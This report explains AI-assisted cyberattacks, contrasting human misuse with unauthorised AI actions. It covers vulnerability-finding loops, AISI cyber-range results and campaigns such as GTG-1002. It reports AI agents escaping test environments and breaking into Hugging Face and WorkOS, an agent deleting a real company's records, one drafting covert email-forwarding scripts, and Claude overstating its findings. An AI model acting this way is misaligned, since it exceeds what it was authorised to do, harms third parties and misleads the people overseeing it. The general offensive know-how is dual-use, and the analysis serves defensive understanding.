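# Malicious use of AI for cyberattacks compared with AI systems that attack on their own

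## What separates misuse of an AI from an AI acting on its own?

A person may use an AI system to attack somebody else's computers, or an AI system may attack them without being asked. Both kinds of attack involve general-purpose AI, meaning models that handle many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that can write and repair software can also find weaknesses in it. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea used Google's Gemini at many stages of their operations during 2025. In July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets.

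The two risks call for different remedies, but journalists and companies often describe them in the same words, so it helps to define the terms first.

### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code, or a sequence of inputs, that makes use of a vulnerability. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* describes an example of both from July 2026. Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, found a vulnerability in the way Discourse, a program for running online forums, processed certain image files. Claude, the model of the AI company Anthropic, then wrote an exploit that gave access to the server behind OpenAI's discussion forum. Discourse fixed the bug on 25 July, the day after the exploit first worked.

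A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix yet available. The Discourse bug was a zero-day while the researchers were working on it. An n-day is a vulnerability that somebody has already disclosed, usually with a fix that many systems have not installed. A fix can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* explains. N-days stay dangerous because a patch is public as soon as the vendor releases it but protects only those who have installed it, says Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

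An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, using the result of each action to choose the next. Nicolas Blank, technology chief of the firm NBConsult, says in IT-Online's *What the OpenAI incident teaches us about workload identity* (2026) that a conventional script follows a fixed sequence, whereas an agent interprets a task, selects its own tools and can find another route when the obvious one fails.

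An agent framework is the software around the model. It supplies tools and memory and divides work among several agents. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes each agent as having its own task within a common objective. ARTEX is the framework that matters most in the events of 2026. Its author published it in July of that year for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak spots. The operator sets a goal, and the agents plan and carry out the steps. Criminals and spies were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

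### Who chose the aim, and who did the work

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, however much of the work the AI does. An unauthorised AI action is one that neither the system's user nor its developer asked for or would have approved. One can tell them apart in a given attack by asking who chose the aim, who carried out the steps, and whether the system stayed within what people had asked of it.

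The "aim" here is the aim of the harmful act, which may differ from the aim of the task in which it occurred. OpenAI's staff set their agents a cybersecurity exam, but no person chose the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents went looking for the answers. OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the exam, Hindustan Times reports.

Autonomy of execution is the share of an operation's steps that the AI carries out without human direction, regardless of who chose the aim, so it is a matter of degree. When a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, a human operator still steered the agents at key decision points. Google's threat researchers investigated a criminal campaign in which an AI ran the search for vulnerable systems and did its own troubleshooting.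 However, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the researchers had seen no fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 16 November. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* summarises its main finding as exploit_agent, a system that turned newly published fixes into exploits and launched them without a person operating it. This was still misuse, because somebody had set the system up to break into other people's websites and it did what that person wanted.

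Autonomy of execution and the origin of the aim are therefore separate dimensions, and a real case can sit at any combination of them.

| | The AI advises or drafts | The AI carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **A person chose the harmful aim** | Misuse: state-sponsored hackers ask Gemini for advice and code in 2025, and run the operations themselves | Misuse: exploit_agent writes and launches exploits for its criminal operator |
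| **No person chose the harmful aim** | Unauthorised AI action: an OpenAI agent drafts scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, and never runs them | Unauthorised AI action: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an exam |

The email scripts only loosely fit the category of an AI that supplies a harmful aim and leaves the work to people, since the agent could presumably have run them itself but did not. OpenAI disclosed the episode on 18 November. It suspects, but is not certain, that the behavior was a side effect of training meant to make its models resist prompt injection (text that an outsider plants to hijack a model's instructions). Better examples are hard to find. One would be an assistant that talks an employee into opening a door. More may appear, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found in August that models from Anthropic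 and OpenAI sometimes used social engineering, the manipulation of people, to achieve their goals.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous", which people use for both kinds of attack. When Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", it meant that AI was carrying out attacks for a criminal. Commentators on the Hugging Face break-in use the same word for systems that went where nobody had sent them. The phrase "autonomous AI attack" in a headline therefore doesn't show whether a criminal was behind it.

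"Loss of control" is a narrower term than unauthorised AI action. Hindustan Times uses it for cases in which an AI system acts outside its intended rules, goals or oversight in a way that makes it hard for operators to stop, steer or reverse its actions. An agent that drafts a harmful script and leaves it unused has done something unauthorised, but its operators have not lost control of it.

### Two earlier ways of drawing the line

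*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) loosely defines malicious use as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covers only scenarios in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine another's security. It leaves unintended harm to the field of AI safety, which tries to make AI systems reliably achieve what their designers and users want. It also excludes threats that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race among developers that lowers safety standards.

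The definition of malicious use depends only on human intent, not on how much of the attack the machine performs, so it covers exploit_agent even though the definition is eight years older. It does not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because no individual or organisation aimed to undermine Hugging Face.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later covered both sides of that line. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are mainly concerned with future systems that match or exceed highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and with harm on the scale of humanity. They intend their four risk areas to apply to AI in general, however:

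- Misuse: a user intentionally has the AI system cause harm, against the intent of the developer.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm, against the intent of the developer.
- Mistakes: the AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so, and the user neither asked for the harm nor intended it.
- Structural risks: harm grows out of the dealings of many people, organisations or AI systems, and a change in one person or one system would not have prevented it.

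Shah and colleagues classify AI risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because a developer handles a hostile person differently from a hostile AI. The developer tries to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. To address misalignment, the developer trains the model to behave well and, in case that fails, limits its access and monitors its actions as it would for an untrusted insider.

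The test then depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define unusually broadly. An AI system "knows" a reason for its harmful output if the reason is intrinsic, meaning that it lies in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict it, even if the model could never put it into words. A reason is extrinsic if it lies in surroundings that nobody described to the system. In their example, an AI tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral. The test doesn't require showing that an AI felt anything like malice, only that the harm came from the system and not from a gap in its information.

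DeepMind warns that its four areas overlap and leave gaps. It mentions a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. In a more ordinary overlap, a model has the information to recognise a burglar's request but fulfils it against its developer's wishes, which meets the literal definitions of both misuse and misalignment. A government that trains its own model for sabotage falls into a gap. The developer wanted the harm, so the case is not misuse in DeepMind's sense, though Brundage and colleagues would count it as malicious use. The burglar and government cases both count as misuse under the definition given above, because a person deliberately set out to do harm.

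"Unauthorised AI action" covers both misalignment and many mistakes. Its drawback is that it groups a system that ignored a boundary with one that nobody had told about the boundary. Its advantage is that outsiders can usually apply it, because they can often learn from people's instructions whether they asked for an act, while finding out what a model "knew" may require access to its internals.

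The distinction also matters because reducing one risk can increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an AI that follows human goals can also follow bad ones. They are writing about future artificial general intelligence, and they hold that some ways of aligning it would, in principle, not raise this risk.

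### Cases that resist sorting

In October 2026 an agent that a security researcher was running in ARTEX for legitimate testing retrieved customer data from WorkOS, a company that provides software to developers. WorkOS says that the agent "escaped its isolated testing environment" and that the contact was "unintended". By that account, nobody chose WorkOS as a target and the agent left its bounds, so this was an unauthorised AI action, although VAPOR PANDA used the same tool for espionage. menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* reports that an independent investigator matched the researcher's records to the company's logs, so there is little doubt whose agent it was. No explanation of how it got out has been published. A victim's logs show which requests arrived and when, but not the agent's instructions, so the public depends on the researcher's account for those.

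The Hacktron case was neither misuse of an AI nor an AI acting on its own, because no one meant harm and Claude did only what the researchers asked. They chose the target, and Claude wrote the exploit they requested. By their own account, they proposed a small change to one of OpenAI's documentation files to prove they had access, stopped once they saw that they could reach sensitive data, and reported what they had found. A criminal would have wanted the same help but might not have got it on the same terms. Mint reports that the researchers began with a special version of Claude Opus 4.8 for qualified security practitioners.

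A reckless user intends no harm but gives an agent far more access than its goal requires. Blank warns that an identity that can read several data sources, call management functions and retrieve secrets can combine actions in ways nobody considered when approving each permission separately. If the agent then does damage, Shah and colleagues would not call it misuse, because the user neither asked for the harm nor intended it. It is an unauthorised AI action, and the user's carelessness explains how far the damage spread. But someone who tells an agent to obtain a rival's price list by whatever means, and would not have minded a break-in, has in effect approved one. The more clearly an instruction covers the harmful step, the more the aim belongs to the person who gave it.

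The hardest case to classify is a model whose operators have told it that it is in a simulation when it is not. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security company Forescout, describes tests in which configuration errors left models with internet access although their instructions presented everything as simulated. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. The testers had asked for an attack but would never have approved one on that company, which makes it an unauthorised AI action. For Shah and colleagues it would look more like a mistake caused by missing context, at least until the model had enough evidence that the business was real. Another of Anthropic's incidents, in which an internal research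 model compromised unrelated accounts before it backed off, suggests that such evidence can build up.

Criminals deliberately give AI systems false assurances that a target is harmless. In 2025 a China-linked hacker got help from Gemini by posing as a contestant in a capture-the-flag competition, where participants hack practice targets. Claude Opus 4.7 had also received a false assurance that its target was harmless, but this was not misuse because Anthropic's testers believed it themselves.

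## How does an AI model find and exploit a software vulnerability?

The technical work of an attack is much the same whether a person or the AI system chooses the goal. The AI model looks for a mistake in the software and then for a way to exploit it. It works in a loop, in which it reads code or probes a running system, guesses where a flaw might be, tests the guess, and uses the result to make a better guess. Once it has a working exploit, it looks for another flaw, or for a password that gives access to another machine, until it reaches its goal.

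### From a guess to a way in

Long before language models existed, security researchers searched for vulnerabilities by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random or malformed data and watching for crashes. Fuzzing takes little effort and requires no understanding of the program, but it tends to miss mistakes that appear only when several conditions coincide. A language model can read the source code as a human reviewer would. It may find, for example, that one part of a program checks a user's permissions while another part that handles the same data does not.

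Google hopes that AI will find vulnerabilities that fuzzing cannot, according to iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*. In 2025 its Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program, that attackers already knew about and were about to exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before the attackers could use it.

If an attacker has no source code, the model has to probe the running system from outside. It sends requests and infers from the replies which software the system runs and how it handles unusual input. This gives the model less information than source code would, and each request could alert the system's owner.

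The model has to test its guesses, and hacking suits trial and error because the result is usually clear. The exploit either gives access or doesn't, and a failed attempt often produces an error message that helps explain why. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an advanced form of this when it tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behavior in any of its earlier simulations.

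One exploit seldom gives an attacker everything. In 2026 several groups exploited a flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that, once inside, they gave themselves higher privileges, copied out data and installed more malware. Stolen credentials can replace an exploit at any point in an attack. A valid password taken from one machine may open the next, even though the second machine has no flaw to fix. Google's researchers stress that AI has not changed these basics. The intrusions they see still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but they happen faster and on a larger scale.

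### What the model contributes and what the framework contributes

The model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, writes an exploit and, if the exploit fails, interprets the failure. The model only produces text, so an agent framework has to run the commands and return the output.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google's researchers found that ARTEX and similar frameworks can all identify and exploit simple vulnerabilities, have a model write attack code for a single use, and change tactics based on live results. Simple vulnerabilities are what Google has seen attackers' frameworks exploit in practice, but the strongest models do considerably more in tests.

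The criminal system exploit_agent, which turned published fixes into attacks, is an example of this division of labour. It was connected to several models, some of them leading commercial products and others running on local machines. An operator using this design can presumably switch to a better model without rebuilding the rest of the system.

The model makes a large difference. Under AISI's test conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, never got through the network that both Astra models broke into every time. But AISI believes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve its results, so a published score reflects the model, the software and the budget.

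*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, with different budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same gain, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore make up some of the difference by using more tokens.

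### Why a published fix makes the work easier

Someone looking for a zero-day has to search the whole program without knowing whether it contains a usable flaw. With an n-day, the developer has already confirmed the flaw exists, and the lines of code changed in the fix show roughly where it was.

In their November 2026 threat report, summarised in NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google's researchers consider language models especially effective against vulnerabilities that already have a fix. An attacker can then concentrate on a limited set of sources: the versions of the code, the release notes, published security research, and proof-of-concept code that shows a flaw can be exploited. Zero-days, which have no fix yet, require a broader analysis. People compared old and new versions of code by hand long before AI could do it, but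 the work took time and skill.

Google's figures on actual attacks are consistent with this reasoning but don't prove it. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days accounted for 8 a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026. By subtraction, n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which accounts for most of the growth.

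Another possible explanation is the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, which doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. This gave attackers more n-days to choose from, whether or not they used AI. Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI more efficient for n-days than for zero-days. Attackers also exploited 22 zero-days in August alone, which makes any shift toward n-days less clear.

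Defenders' own use of AI adds to the supply of n-days. For example, Hacktron, the company that used Claude to get into OpenAI's forum, discovered the BeyondTrust flaw with its AI research agent, and one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure. Flaws found by AI also tend to be serious. Of those that Google's researchers identified as probably AI-discovered, half let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers attribute much of this difference to people pointing their AI agents mostly at sensitive infrastructure.

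### How well models do in tests

Most of the detailed public measurements of AI hacking ability come from AISI, which has tested models since 2023. Its simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These range from tasks suited to a data analyst with little knowledge of security to expert tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

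These puzzles test one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticised them as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

The best known of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and each run is limited to 100 million tokens. Another range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent, "Zero Energy", is a company network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

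| Range | Model | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
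| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for the later Mythos version and GPT-5.5. AISI had at first credited GPT-5.5 with two complete runs, not three. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the Cooling Tower network and did not finish, so its result reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

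Scores on a long attack can jump between two versions of the same model because small gains in reliability at each step add up. Suppose that all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and that success at one did not affect the next. A model that finished 3 runs in 10 would then succeed at each step with probability 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, and one that finished 6 in 10 would succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the rate of complete attacks. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent can retry some of them, but small gains still add up.

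AISI measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability. AISI sets that probability at 80% and measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens for each.

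In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

The estimate has weak points. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite is too easy to show the limit of that model's ability. However, the trend up to February does not depend on any single model, since leaving any one out moves the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same quantity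 for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that the cyber figure is due to AISI's choice of tasks.

AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models started without login credentials for the target company's systems. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research.

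GPT-6.2 Astra did so in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The Last Ones tests whether a model can find a route that the test's designers know about. In Zero Energy, the models had to find routes that the designers had not put there, which is closer to what a skilled attacker does. AISI regards its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

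The security firm Irregular, which evaluated GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI, uses a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but left the other 62% unsolved.

OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI adds in its safety documentation that the model can do this "with the right tools and access".

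### What the simulations leave out

The most important thing missing from these tests is a defender who responds. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and shutting them out. A defender's absence matters because the AI attacks seen so far are noisy. Google's researchers say that current frameworks trade stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. A security team that noticed GPT-6 Astra early would have had a median of nearly two days to stop it.

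AISI lists several other conditions that helped the models:

- It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.
- One of Windows' built-in protections for credentials was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

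The simulated network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. Real networks could be harder or easier to attack. A cloud provider may have stronger defences than a company's own server room, but a real network also has forgotten machines and staff who can be deceived, and Zero Energy had neither. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

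Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, wrote that these results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Both judgments seem right to us, because the test gives little evidence about well-staffed defenders and many organisations do not have them.

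### What happens when an attacker tries again

A success rate of 3 in 10 may sound reassuring, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.83. Trying again is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run of The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so five runs would cost about $425.

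The figure of 0.83 assumes that attempts are independent, but they may share a cause of failure. A model that lacks a skill required for one step will probably stall at that step every time. AISI has seen models stall at particular points in its ranges, although it cannot tell from the records whether they lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Suppose a model always fails on half of all targets and succeeds on the other half with probability 0.6 per attempt. The average success rate is still 0.3, but the probability that at least one of five attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5), or about 0.49. In the extreme case, if a model always succeeds on 30% of targets and never on the rest, repeated attempts do not help.

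A defender who notices the first attempt can also make the next one less likely to succeed. But an agent that keeps notes on its failures may do better on its second try. An attacker can also switch models. AISI tried several on its own cloud system and found that they had different strengths. Runs of two models that miss different things are closer to independent than two runs of the same model.

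The 0.3 is uncertain. Three successes in ten runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The chance of at least one success in five independent attempts could therefore be as low as 29% or higher than 99%.

Criminals who do not care which organisation they break into can spread their attempts over many targets. If an exploit works against 1 system in 100, an attacker who tries it on 1,000 systems will succeed ten times on average. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Information Age that the wider reach of such campaigns will probably make up for any fall in their success rates.

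### Exploits that do not work

Models often produce exploits that look right but fail. In May 2026 Google reported what it believed to be the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. It was meant to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a widely used administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but their mistakes in implementing it probably interfered with the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

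The PHP flaws made public in October 2026 show both how much AI can help and how often it fails. PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers, and many systems, including WordPress, depend on it. The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) explains that a flaw in one website usually affects only that site, while a flaw in PHP itself can expose every site that runs a vulnerable version. PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities on 21 October. Both could cause PHP to treat leftover or half-prepared data in memory as valid, which could let an outsider run code on the server without logging in.

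The underlying mistakes had been there for decades. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), say that proving the mistakes were exploitable took an exceptionally complex chain of steps, close to the limit of what human researchers could manage. They say leading AI models "substantially reduced that barrier".

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* reports that hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online after the fixes came out. Language models had probably written them. We think they most likely failed because a fix narrows the search for the mistake but does not show how to use it to break in, which was the hard part in PHP's case. A model can produce a plausible exploit in minutes, but only a test against a running system shows whether it works, and whoever posted these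 had either skipped that test or ignored the result.

The fakes still did damage because security staff had to check each one while looking for signs of real attacks, which were also happening. Details of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready, along with two early exploits that iTnews could not confirm as working (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026). Amazon's cloud division recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, according to the timeline in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*. On the day of the release, Amazon reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaws widely.

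## How have people used AI in real cyberattacks?

People first used general-purpose AI in cyberattacks for advice and drafting, and did the attacking themselves. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of published reports, has five entries from February 2024 on hacking groups that used ChatGPT, including Forest Blizzard and Charcoal Typhoon. It classes the AI's role as assisting a human in all 27 of its entries for 2024, including these five. Attackers have since handed more and more of the work to AI, and in November 2026 Google described a system that launched exploits without human approval.

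### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected someone using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack companies and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology firms, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and alerted the authorities.

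Three months earlier, Anthropic had investigated an attacker who entered networks through compromised remote-access connections and used Claude once inside, with people directing the work throughout. GTG-1002 went further by building an agent framework around Claude. A person entered a target, and Claude agents mapped its network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and reported back. A person had to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to copy out. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the theft of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

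Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the volume and pace of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. In the two examples, people supplied between about 1% and 14% of the working time, which roughly fits the estimate. But tactical work does not include choosing targets, and Anthropic does not explain how it weighed a two-minute decision to attack against an hour of scanning. Even if the estimate is right, people may have made every important decision.

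Outside researchers doubted parts of this account when it came out, and Anthropic had given them little evidence to check it against. Its report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own logs. Anthropic also sees only what happens inside Claude, so if the attackers did a good deal by hand, it would have no way of knowing that the AI's share was lower than reported.

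The campaign was also less successful than the headline percentage might suggest. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude mostly ran ordinary open-source programs for testing security. Anthropic takes this as a sign that such attacks will spread, because anyone can get the tools. A sceptic could equally conclude that much of the campaign was conventional automation directed by a language model.

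Anthropic sells Claude, and its report urges security teams to adopt AI for defence, so it has some interest in a dramatic story. Only Anthropic holds the records of what Claude did. Its claim that Claude broke into real organisations for a hostile group rests on those records and seems sound. The figure of 80% to 90% is Anthropic's own estimate, made with a method that nobody else can repeat.

### Espionage and data theft in 2026

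Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they do not represent typical misuse. For this report, it published technical traces for several of them.

The most elaborate espionage case is GTG-20006, a group Anthropic considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. It targeted more than 20 ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how that system was built. It also took mail from at least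 eight organisations that used cloud email, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most unusually, its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rewrote and rebuilt any detected program until the product no longer recognised it. Security companies have long slowed attackers by publishing new detection rules, because each rule forced attackers to spend time on new tools. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new rules faster than defenders can write them. It doesn't report how often or how quickly the group's agents succeeded, so this claim remains largely untested.

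People still made each targeting decision. They stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions that drove the agents, although some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no one involved. Outside evidence supports part of the case, since Microsoft's threat researchers had described one of the group's methods, exploiting hotel guest Wi-Fi, in July 2026.

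Criminals have let AI agents do more of the work. Anthropic groups several of these criminals under the label GTG-50014 and suspects that they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them specialised in breaking into a company to reach its customers. In an attack carried out almost entirely by AI agents, this affiliate entered a software provider, extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's client organisations, and then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 corporate customers. Anthropic gives a time of about 34 hours, apparently for the token theft alone.

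The group's other break-ins were also fast. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another victim, a technology provider, lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. At an energy company, the attackers claimed they could remotely control electric car charging in customers' homes, but Anthropic does not confirm this.

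More autonomous attacks did not necessarily do more damage. In a separate attack on a software provider, the attacker used Claude to help understand the provider's interfaces and build tools for bulk copying. The attacker stole data belonging to thousands of client organisations, far more than the 200 in the largely automated theft. Anthropic writes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases it reports. Autonomy reduces the labour an attack needs, so one person can run more attacks, but the value of what an attacker can reach depends on the target.

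The people behind these operations had very different resources. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations, included two computing undergraduates. Its AI agents looked for flaws in network equipment and tested exploits in the group's own laboratory, and one effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. A separate Anthropic study of accounts it had banned also found that attackers no longer need to be among the most skilled to work across every stage of an attack.

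### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own agent framework, but a year later attackers could download one. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, counts 154 open-source frameworks for hacking with AI agents. By his count, 26 attacker groups are known to have used only 14 of these frameworks in real operations, and seven are linked to confirmed breaches.

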